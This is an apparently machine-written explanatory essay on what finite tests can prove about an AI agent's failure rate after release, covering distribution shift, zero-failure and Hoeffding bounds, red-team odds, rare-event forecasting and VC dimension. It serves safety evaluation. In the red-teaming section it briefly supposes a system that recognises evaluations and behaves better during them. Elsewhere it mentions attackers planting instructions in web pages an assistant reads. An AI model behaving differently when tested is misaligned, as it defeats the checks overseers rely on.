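# Learning-theoretic bounds on deployment risk when deployment differs from the tests

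## Test distribution, deployment distribution and risk

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what one can infer from a finite set of examples about cases outside the set. Its best-known results show that a program that does well on enough randomly chosen examples will, with high probability, do about as well on further examples from the same source. Developers reason this way, mostly informally, whenever they test an AI system and then release it. But the tests and the inputs after release rarely come from the same source, because testers choose the tests, while users and anyone else who can put text in front of the system produce the later inputs. How much a developer can infer from a good test result about performance on those later inputs depends on how the two sources are related, and learning theory has fairly precise terms for describing that relationship.

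### Inputs, hypotheses and risk

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic terms with the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Each papaya is an *input*. A *hypothesis* is a function from inputs to outputs that a learner might return, here a rule that maps every combination of colour and softness to "tasty" or "not tasty". The papayas the newcomer has already tasted form the *sample*. The theory usually assumes that the sample consists of *independent draws* from one probability distribution. In the example, this means that the mix of papayas at the market stays fixed and that the papayas already drawn do not affect which one is drawn next.

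A *loss* assigns a number to each result, most simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a hypothesis is its expected loss on inputs from a stated distribution, so with this simple loss the risk is the failure rate. Risk is defined only relative to a distribution, and a rule that works at one market may do badly at the next.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of all functions the learner can return. The newcomer might consider only rules that draw a rectangle in the plane of colour and softness and call every papaya inside it tasty. If the correct function lies in the class, the problem is *realisable*. This is a strong assumption, because two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rectangle is always right. Without the assumption, the setting is *agnostic*, and the learner can only aim to come close to the best hypothesis in the class.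 For a neural network, the class contains every function that some setting of its weights would produce. The class matters when a bound has to hold for whatever function training returns, but not when the bound is for one finished system chosen before the tests.

### An assistant with 3,000 clean tests

Suppose an assistant carries out computer tasks on a user's behalf, such as answering mail, editing files, filling in forms and making purchases. A failure is an unauthorised action, which is any action the user or the user's employer has not permitted. The loss is 1 if a task contains at least one such action and 0 otherwise.

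The input has to include more than the user's request. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a typical run of such a system can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. These calls depend on files, networks and other things beyond the conversation, all of which belong to the input. Chance also matters, because a language model picks its words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how often repeated sampling from the same query leads to an undesired output, and found many queries with a small but non-zero probability of it. It is simplest to count the model's random numbers as part of the input too. The assistant is then one fixed hypothesis, and every input either leads to an unauthorised action or does not. The *failure region* is the set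 of inputs that lead to one.

Call the *test distribution*, from which the lab draws its test tasks, P, and the *deployment distribution*, which the assistant meets after release, Q. The failure region has a share *a* of the inputs under P and a share *b* under Q:

a = P(failure region), b = Q(failure region).

So *a* is the risk under the test distribution and *b* is the *deployment risk*. The lab draws m = 3,000 tasks independently from P and sees no failure. If a developer had produced the 3,000 tasks by rewording thirty templates, they would not be independent draws, and the count would overstate the evidence. The assistant will then carry out 1,000,000 tasks from Q. The ratio of deployment tasks to test tasks is, if anything, smaller here than in practice. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive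 billions a day.

This example raises two separate worries, scale and *shift*, which means any difference between P and Q. Jones and colleagues isolate scale by writing down both distributions and then assuming that they are equal. Even then, a behaviour too rare to show up in a small test can appear in a much larger deployment. With shift, the behaviour may also become more common.

The failure rate counts deleting a company's archive and opening a calendar without permission as one failure each. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, objects that the losses of learning theory are abstract quantities, while the harm to people from an error may be severe for some inputs and trivial for others. He also notes that a released system meets a finite number of cases. With deployment risk *b*, the expected number of failures in the million tasks is *b* times 1,000,000, but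 the actual number can be higher or lower.

### The two small numbers in a bound

A guarantee based on a sample has to allow for both an imperfect system and an unrepresentative sample. The tolerated error ε is the risk that the lab is prepared to accept from the system. The parameter δ is the probability that the bound fails because the sample is unrepresentative. In the papaya story, 70% of the island's papayas might be tasty, yet every one the newcomer tries could be bad. A larger sample makes such bad luck less likely, but no method of reasoning from samples can rule it out.

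Together the two numbers give a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *bound*: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the risk is at most ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit the PAC model to Leslie Valiant (1984) and its formal agnostic version to David Haussler (1992). In the agnostic version, ε instead limits how much worse the learner's hypothesis is than the best one in the class, so if the best one is poor, a hypothesis can satisfy the bound and still fail often.

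A δ of 5% means that if a lab repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh draws, it would arrive at a false bound at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular assistant has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Nobody can tell from a bound alone whether it is false.

A more serious mistake is to read "for every distribution" in the definition of PAC learning as protection against shift. The phrase means that the lab may sample from any distribution, even an unknown one, but the risk is measured on that same distribution. Neither ε nor δ accounts for a difference between the test and deployment distributions. Running three million tests instead of 3,000 could make both numbers much smaller, but they would still apply only to risk under P, the distribution from which the tests were drawn.

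### How deployment can differ

In the mildest kind of shift, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. For the assistant, covariate shift might mean more payroll tasks or longer mail threads than in the tests, under unchanged rules about what it may do. Because neither the assistant nor the rules change, the failure region is the same set of inputs before and after release, but its share of the inputs changes from *a* to *b*.

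The right answers can also change, which is called *concept shift*. Suppose an employer decides in March that sending files to outside contractors now needs approval. Sending them without approval was harmless in February but now counts as a failure, so the failure region grows even if the mix of tasks stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any system that generalises from data, because the change comes from outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. Robustness to some changes may still be possible, because the kind of shift depends partly on what counts as the input. If the assistant reads the current policy at the start of each task, the policy is part of the input, and a new policy is then a covariate shift, in which the input is unfamiliar but its right answer is fixed.

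Finally, the release can change the inputs. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges that applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper maps each model to the distribution that results from using it, and defines the model's performative risk as its expected loss under that distribution. In the notation used here, Q becomes Q(h), where h is the system the lab releases, so the deployment distribution is undefined until h is specified.

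Releasing the assistant seems almost certain to change the distribution it meets. Users who find it dependable will give it harder tasks and wider permissions, and attackers will plant instructions in web pages that they expect it to read. If the lab fixes the faults found in the first month, the updated assistant will meet a somewhat different distribution from the one that exposed them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model, and its release then shifts the distribution again. The shift can change the inputs, as harder tasks do (a covariate shift), or change the outcome for the same inputs, as the bank's interest rate does for applicants with the same features.

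Perdomo and colleagues prove results in this setting about when repeated retraining converges, but they assume that similar models lead to similar distributions. They also assume that the map from models to distributions stays fixed over time, so that releasing the same model on two different dates produces the same distribution. This last assumption looks optimistic for an assistant whose users and attackers both learn from experience.

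### Two measures of the difference

For example, the assistant might hold administrator rights in 1% of test tasks and 3% of deployment tasks.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Of the two possible outcomes here, "administrator task" has probability 0.01 under P and 0.03 under Q, and "ordinary task" has probability 0.99 under P and 0.97 under Q. Both differ by 0.02, so the distance is 0.02. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same input.

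The *density ratio* of an input is its probability under deployment divided by its probability under test. It is 0.03/0.01 = 3 for administrator tasks and 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for ordinary tasks.

The two measures can disagree sharply about how bad a shift is:

| Administrator tasks in tests | Administrator tasks in deployment | Total variation distance | Density ratio for administrator tasks |
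|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.02 | 3 |
| 0.001% | 1% | about 0.01 | 1,000 |
| none | 1% | 0.01 | infinite |

The test and deployment distributions in the middle row are closer than those in the top row by one measure but much further apart by the other. Three thousand tests would most likely include no administrator tasks, while the million deployment tasks would include about 10,000.

Real tasks vary more than this two-way division shows, so it can only understate the difference between the tests and deployment. Administrator tasks in deployment may differ from those in the tests, and a finer division would then show a larger distance and a larger maximum ratio. Both measures also do not detect concept shift when applied to inputs alone. If only the rules change, the distance stays at 0 and every ratio at 1. Detecting such a change requires comparing distributions over pairs of an input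 and its right answer.

### When nobody can verify the deployment distribution

Computing any of these numbers requires some knowledge of Q. Following decision theory, Varshney uses "risk" only when the distribution of outcomes is known, and "epistemic uncertainty" when it is unknown or only partly known. He adds that it may be impossible to know which distribution the samples come from, in which case the standard corrections for covariate shift cannot be used.

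Developers may be unable to verify an assistant's performance on the deployment distribution for several reasons. Before release, they have no sample from it. After release, they may have logs of what the assistant did but no labels for whether each action was authorised. Unlabelled logs can show that the inputs have changed, but they are not enough to measure the failure rate or detect a change in the right answers. The distribution may also keep changing, so by the time reviewers have labelled June's tasks, the labels may no longer represent current use. Williams and colleagues found signs of such change at OpenAI. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within the life of one model than between one model and its successor, although updates to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison.

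A lab about to release a new kind of system has no sample from Q, but a lab replacing an existing system can use the old one's traffic. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model, removed that model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and used an automated grader to label the results. For GPT-5.4, they could then separate the error caused by changes in the conversations from the error caused by unfaithful replay. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error in any predicted rate would have been a factor of about 2.5, which is encouraging for ordinary chat. But to calculate that figure they needed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, which nobody has before release. The figure is evidence that the shift was modest for that release, and a lab has to assume that the next release will be similar.

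That assumption is doubtful in some cases. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, OpenAI acknowledges the concern that any release will shift the inputs, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method is robust to a sudden jump in a model's abilities or tools. According to OpenAI, the method as used in their experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If an assistant acts on real accounts, running it on live systems to sample its true inputs could cause the harm the lab wants to forecast, so the lab has to simulate the tools. Outside evaluators usually have less data to work with because user conversations are private and labs generally cannot share them, as OpenAI notes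 on its alignment blog.

The lab in the example has 3,000 clean results from P, perhaps some older traffic that resembles Q to an unknown degree, and nothing from Q itself. The clean results support a ceiling of about 0.1% on *a*. To derive a ceiling on *b* from them, someone has to add a premise that links the two distributions. The premise might be that Q equals P or lies within some stated distance of it, that the assistant can recognise tasks unlike its tests and decline them, or that people will report failures soon enough for the lab to act.

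## What a passed test proves about one fixed system

The 0.1% ceiling on *a*, the assistant's failure rate under the test distribution, comes from a short calculation that assumes nothing about how the assistant works inside. But it requires that the lab chose the assistant before drawing the tests, and that the tests are independent draws.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose *a* equals some number p. Each test task then passes with probability 1 − p, and since the tasks are independent, all m of them pass with probability

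(1 − p)^m.

With 3,000 tests, a system that fails on 1% of tasks has less than one chance in a trillion of a clean run. At a failure rate of 0.1% the chance is 5%, and at 0.01% it is 74%. A clean run is therefore overwhelming evidence against a rate of 1% and hardly any evidence against 0.01%. The choice of δ settles where to draw the line. The lab excludes every p that would have produced a clean run with probability δ or less. Because (1 − p)^m is never larger than e^(−pm), this excludes every rate above

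ln(1/δ) / m.

If the true failure rate is above ln(1/δ)/n, the system passes n independent tests without a failure with probability at most δ. The lab therefore reports a bound that is too low with probability at most δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the numerator from 3 to 6.9, so the same 3,000 tests support a ceiling of 0.23% instead of 0.1%. Lowering the ceiling requires more testing, because a ceiling ten times lower takes ten times as many clean tests.

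A rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 unauthorised actions in 1,000,000 tasks, and a shift between testing and deployment could raise that rate. The true number may be much smaller, or zero, but the tests cannot show this. To show that the expected number of failures is below one, the lab must bound the failure rate at one in a million, which takes about 3 million clean tests. In general, a deployment of N tasks requires N × ln(1/δ) clean tests, or about three tests per deployed task at 95% confidence. Even then, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 63%. Showing that this chance is below 5% would take about 58 million clean tests.

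Much lower failure rates can also cause trouble. A system that fails on six tasks in a million has a 98% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and then fails about six times in a million tasks after release.

### When some tests fail

If three of the 3,000 tasks fail, the same reasoning still works. The exact ceiling is the largest p that would give three or fewer failures with probability at least δ. There is also a cruder formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any loss between 0 and 1, including a graded score for how harmful an action was. Write â for the average loss on the tests. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

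a ≤ â + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The proof takes an exponential of the gap between *a* and â to turn a sum over tests into a product. Because the tests are independent, the expectation of that product splits into m separate factors. No factor can be large, because a loss between 0 and 1 can vary only so much. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its mean, then shows that the gap exceeds t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root.

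| Failures in 3,000 tests | Exact ceiling at 95% | Failures this allows in 1,000,000 tasks | Hoeffding ceiling at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 5,600 | 2.6% |

When failures are rare, Hoeffding's formula requires far more tests than necessary. It has to hold even for a system that fails half the time, whose results vary much more from sample to sample than those of a system that rarely fails. Its error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so getting the ceiling on the failure rate down to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion tests instead of 3 million. A lab with a simple count of failures should use the exact ceiling.

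### The same limit in reliability engineering

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot overcome this limit for life-critical software. They considered a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 114 years, on average, to produce one failure, which is too little data for a good estimate.

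Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly on a test bench. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take 16 days. An AI assistant is arguably closer to this exception than a flight computer, because the number of tasks is what matters and a lab can run many copies at once. Three million test tasks may be affordable, but judging whether each one contained an unauthorised action is probably harder. Butler and Finelli also warn that checking the answers can take much longer than running the program.

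Fixing faults as they appear yields diminishing gains in reliability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give data from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Their explanation is that faults which cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing each one improves the system less.

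Littlewood and Strigini also answer a question that the zero-failure bound leaves open, namely how probable it is that the system will go on working. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance, the probability of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

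t₀ / (t + t₀).

The chance of another failure-free stretch as long as the one already seen is therefore 50%. With tasks in place of hours, the assistant has a 50% chance of completing its next 3,000 tasks without failure and about a 0.3% chance of completing the whole million. An observer with good prior reasons to trust the system could be more optimistic, but the tests can't supply those reasons. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours has to believe that almost from the start.

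Developers have also tried to get around the limit by multiplying small probabilities. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority vote, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, joint failures happen about once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures actually happened once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often, a century of testing would most likely show none. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A lab also assumes independence when it multiplies the assistant's failure rate by a monitor's miss rate.

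According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing for safety-related software but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How far a clean result should move belief

A regulator may care less about an upper bound on risk than about how much a test run with no failures should change its opinion of the system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, works this out. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and a reader can check it by hand.

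Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system. On one, it produces harmful output at a rate p. On the other, the rate is p/2, since a 50% reduction is, according to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean run on m independent prompts multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by the *likelihood ratio*

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^m.

At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve those odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. Kaur also gives a figure of 299 prompts, which meets a different standard, the zero-failure bound. A system with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299. That bound doesn't account for how often the better system would pass. A system with a 0.5% rate would pass all 299 only about 22% of the time, so a clean run reduces the odds by a factor of about 4.5, although it excludes the 1% rate at 95% confidence.

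The rarer the harm, the more clean tests it takes to halve the odds that the system has a given failure rate rather than half that rate. If the largest feasible benchmark has 100,000 independent trials, a perfect score cannot halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. With the assistant's 3,000 tests, that limit is about 4.6 in 10,000. For a failure rate of one in a million, 3,000 clean tests lower the odds by about 0.15%.

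These thresholds depend on which harm rates are compared. Testing a rate of 1% against zero, rather than against 0.5%, would need about half as many prompts. The thresholds also depend on how much evidence the decision requires, which Kaur derives from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, needs the tests to reduce those odds a hundredfold. This takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

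Random prompts are an inefficient way to tell the hypotheses apart, because both systems pass almost every one. A better procedure usually produces a failure in the worse system and seldom does in the better one. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. An unsafe system has a 10% chance of withstanding the campaign and a safe one has a 90% chance, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 prompts to do the same when the two harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. A high success rate against unsafe systems is not enough on its own. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, five independent failed attempts reduce the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

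The success rates in these examples are invented, and measuring real ones is hard. Kaur suggests running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. But if the system under test recognises evaluations and behaves better during them, the success rate on the reference model will be higher than the campaign's success rate on that system. A hundred probes within one campaign, each adapted to the last reply, count as one trial.

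A test campaign might well distinguish an assistant with an exploitable weakness from one without it, but it is much less clear how any campaign could distinguish a failure rate of two in a million tasks from one in a million. The expected number of failures after release depends on that rate.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of passes and failures doesn't show whether any of the 3,000 tasks came close to an unauthorised action. Jones and colleagues measure this with a query's *elicitation probability*, their name for the chance that the query leads to the unwanted output. They estimate it by repeated sampling or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a large deployment.

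The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability v into a score, −log(−log v). If the assumption is right, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases linearly once the score is high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

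For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value, which is impressive for events that never appeared in the test. Over all the misuse settings, though, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Going from 3,000 tasks to 1,000,000, as the assistant does, is an increase by a factor of about 330, which is within the three orders of magnitude that Jones and colleagues tried.

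Even when the tests and deployment have the same distribution, the straight line can miss a separate kind of risky input. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves a payroll system that confuses the assistant. The tests have about a 3% chance of including such a task, so the ten highest test scores will probably not reflect the problem, yet deployment will include about ten such tasks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies this weakness and proposes training models to make the forecasts more accurate.

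*Importance sampling* estimates how often rare failures occur. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more likely, then weights each failure down by how much more likely it became. A failure made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to outputs, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model to estimate how often the original would answer a given query harmfully.

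In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such estimates against known answers. They ran more than four billion random inputs through small transformers with one, two or four layers to find words that the models produce with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best. Another method also beat ordinary sampling. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them, so that n real samples yield n² artificial ones.

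Both methods needed a precisely specified input distribution. In the experiments, every word of the input was independent of the others and the "failure" was a single word, neither of which is true of an assistant's tasks. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Importance sampling would fail entirely on this model because nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, even though the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

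*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports a version of this problem in practice. For the rarest words, the search for inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a careless reader could take for proof of safety. The method that assumes independence tended to overestimate. The paper's alternative reaches a rare event in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities, so six successive one-in-ten steps give one in a million. This method had lower bias, but when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimates could score better, and it may be the better choice for catastrophic failures.

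None of these methods gives a guarantee with a stated δ for a system like the assistant. They can estimate lower failure rates than counting can because they add assumptions about the shape of the tail, the input distribution or the model's activations. 3,000 clean tests cannot confirm those assumptions at the failure rates that matter.

### What breaks the bound without any shift

The zero-failure bound can also fail when Q equals P. For tests that come in related groups, such as 3,000 tasks reworded from thirty templates, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With a hundred variants of each template and a correlation of just 0.1, the tests would be equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the ceiling would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The correction is approximate. If all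 variants of a template always passed or failed together, the lab would in effect have only thirty tests, and the ceiling would be 9.5%.

The scorer that decides whether a task contained an unauthorised action can be wrong too. If it catches each failure with probability s, the clean run limits s × *a* instead of *a*, and the ceiling on *a* becomes ln(1/δ)/(sm). A scorer that catches 80% of failures raises the ceiling only from 0.1% to 0.125%. A more serious problem is a scorer that always misses a particular kind of failure, such as a change made through a tool whose logs it never receives. For that kind, s is zero, so no number of clean tests gives a ceiling. Reviewers who re-read only the flagged tasks will remove false alarms but won't find the misses. Planting known failures among the tests would reveal some of these misses.

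A scorer must also define failure, and the definition can change which system looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that 6.1% of responses from GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to a set of stress-test prompts were gibberish. Google's Gemma gave almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.1% of its responses. Counting gibberish as a failure adds about 61,000 incidents per million such queries to the total for GPT-OSS.

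Finally, the lab may use the tests to choose the system. In the simplest case, it repairs the assistant after each failure and reruns the same 3,000 tasks until all of them pass. Because the lab stops only after a clean run, that run is very little evidence about other tasks. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce new faults, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except through a long further run without failures. For the bound to apply, that run has to use fresh tasks.

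Fresh tasks are not enough if the lab tests many versions and releases whichever one passes. Suppose it has twenty versions, all with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and gives each its own 3,000 tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The lab can correct for this with a union bound over the twenty versions, which divides δ by twenty and raises the ceiling on the failure rate to 0.2%.

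## Bounds that cover a whole class of hypotheses

Dividing δ by twenty corrects for twenty versions because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A version with a failure rate above p passes all 3,000 tests with probability at most e^(−3000p), so the probability that at least one such version among the twenty passes is at most 20 × e^(−3000p). Setting this bound to 5% gives p = ln(20/0.05)/3000, or about 0.2%. The sum bound holds even when the events are dependent, so the lab can run all twenty versions on the same 3,000 tasks.

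The ceiling grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it rises slowly as candidates are added. It is 0.33% with a thousand candidates and 0.56% with a million. The same argument applies to machine learning, where the candidates are the hypotheses in a class and the learner picks one because it fits the examples.

### The realisable theorem

Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite, with |H| members, and the learner returns a hypothesis that makes no error on m independent examples. In a realisable problem such a hypothesis always exists. The theorem is that if

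m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned hypothesis has a risk of at most ε.

The proof starts with a single hypothesis whose risk is above ε. As with a single system under test, it gets all m independent examples right with probability at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most

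|H| × e^(−εm).

If we require this to be at most δ and take logarithms, we get ln|H| − εm ≤ ln δ, which rearranges to the condition on m. If no hypothesis with risk above ε fits the examples, every hypothesis that fits them has risk at most ε, including the one the learner returned.

The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chose its hypothesis. The hypotheses that agree with all the data seen so far form the *version space*, and the theorem bounds the risk of every member at once, so a learner that picked from the version space at random would have the same guarantee as one that chose carefully.

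Suppose a filter decides whether the assistant may send a file, using 20 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the recipient is an employee and whether the file is confidential. A rule can require an attribute to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, and the filter approves the file only if every requirement holds. Such a rule is called a *conjunction*. There are about 3^20, or 3.5 billion, of them, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 22. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires (22 + 3)/0.01, or about 2,500, examples. Testing one rule chosen in advance requires about 300 for the same ε and δ, so choosing among all 3.5 billion requires about 2,200 more.

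The learner can find a suitable rule without checking every one. It can start with a rule that requires every attribute to be both true and false, and so approves nothing. Each time it sees an example of a file that should go out, it deletes the requirements that the file violates. If some conjunction is correct, the resulting rule always fits the examples.

Larger classes can make the theorem useless. In the lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory*, Gomes gives the example of all Boolean functions, which are all the ways to assign yes or no to the inputs. With 20 attributes there are about a million inputs and 2^(1,048,576) functions. The theorem then requires about 73 million examples, roughly 70 per possible input. That number is pessimistic, but any learner would have trouble with this class, because knowing the right answers on some inputs doesn't help determine the answers on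 the others. Even if all inputs were equally likely, it would take about 4.8 million draws to see 99% of them.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

An employer's real policy on sending files is probably not a conjunction of 20 attributes. In the agnostic setting the learner returns the rule with the fewest errors, which may still make some. Write a(h) for the risk of a hypothesis h under the test distribution and â(h) for its average loss on the sample. Applying Hoeffding's inequality in both directions to each hypothesis, and then adding up the probabilities of failure, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the class satisfies

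|a(h) − â(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

Both directions matter because the returned rule may look better than it is while the best rule looks worse than it is. The returned rule's risk can therefore exceed the best rule's by up to twice the right-hand side.

With this change, reducing the right-hand side to 0.01 for the file filter takes about 128,000 examples instead of 2,500. With twenty versions and 3,000 tests, the margin is 3.3 percentage points, compared with a ceiling of 0.2% for a version that passed every test.

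In the agnostic case the required sample grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε because the learner may have to tell a failure rate of 30% from one of 31%. In the realisable case a single error rules a hypothesis out, and a hypothesis with risk ε makes an error about once in 1/ε examples. A failure rate observed on m examples typically differs from the true rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/m), so reducing the difference to ε takes about p(1 − p)/ε² examples. For ε = 1%, that is 2,100 examples when p is 30% but only about 100 when p is 1%. When p is about as small as ε, the number needed is roughly 1/ε again. A bound that accounts for the variance of the loss can therefore recover much of the faster rate, even if no hypothesis is perfect.

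### Infinite classes and VC dimension

We can't get a bound by counting the rectangles in the papaya example, because there are infinitely many. But on any given set of papayas, most rectangles give the same labels as another rectangle, and only the number of different labellings matters for the bound.

The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of rectangles with sides parallel to the axes has VC dimension 4. If four papayas lie at the points of a diamond, then for each of the 16 ways to label them, some rectangle contains exactly the tasty ones. This is impossible with five papayas, because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest papayas also contains the fifth, so no rectangle can exclude only that one.

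If the VC dimension is d, the class can label n inputs in at most (en/d)^d different ways (for n ≥ d), which for large n is far fewer than the 2^n conceivable ways. To use this, the proof imagines a second sample of m examples from the same distribution. A hypothesis that fits the first sample but has a risk above ε will probably make at least εm/2 errors on the second. Since all 2m examples come from one distribution, randomly swapping examples between the two samples changes no probabilities, and the chance that k errors all land in the second sample is at most 2^(−k). The union bound now runs over the labellings of 2m examples instead of the hypotheses. The probability that any hypothesis with a risk above ε fits the first sample is then at most

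2 × (2em/d)^d × 2^(−εm/2).

For rectangles, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 12,000 examples. In the agnostic case, a similar argument gives a margin of

√( 8 × (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m )

for every hypothesis in the class at once.

The constants are larger than necessary, but the dependence on d cannot be removed. For any learner, there is some distribution on which it needs on the order of d/ε examples. These difficult distributions put most of their weight on one input and spread the rest thinly over the other inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough for every distribution, so the class is not PAC-learnable.

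### The count for a large network

A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 7.8 × 10^10. The table shows the realisable bound for 3,000 tests without a failure, at 95% confidence.

| Candidates | Logarithm of their number | Ceiling on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One system chosen in advance | 0 | 0.10% |
| 20 versions | 3.0 | 0.20% |
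| 1,000,000 versions | 13.8 | 0.56% |
| Conjunctions over 20 attributes | 22 | 0.83% |
| All Boolean functions of 20 attributes | 727,000 | none |
| Network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters | 78 billion | none |

In the last row, the formula gives an upper bound of about 26 million on a rate that cannot exceed 1. Learning theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. Reducing it to 1 would take 78 billion clean, independent examples, and reducing it to 0.1% would take 78 trillion.

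A more careful count would not help much, because neural networks are often flexible enough to fit training data with random labels, as Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Some settings of the weights therefore fit the real training data but give wrong answers on new data, and a bound that treats all settings alike has to allow for them.

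### Paying by description length

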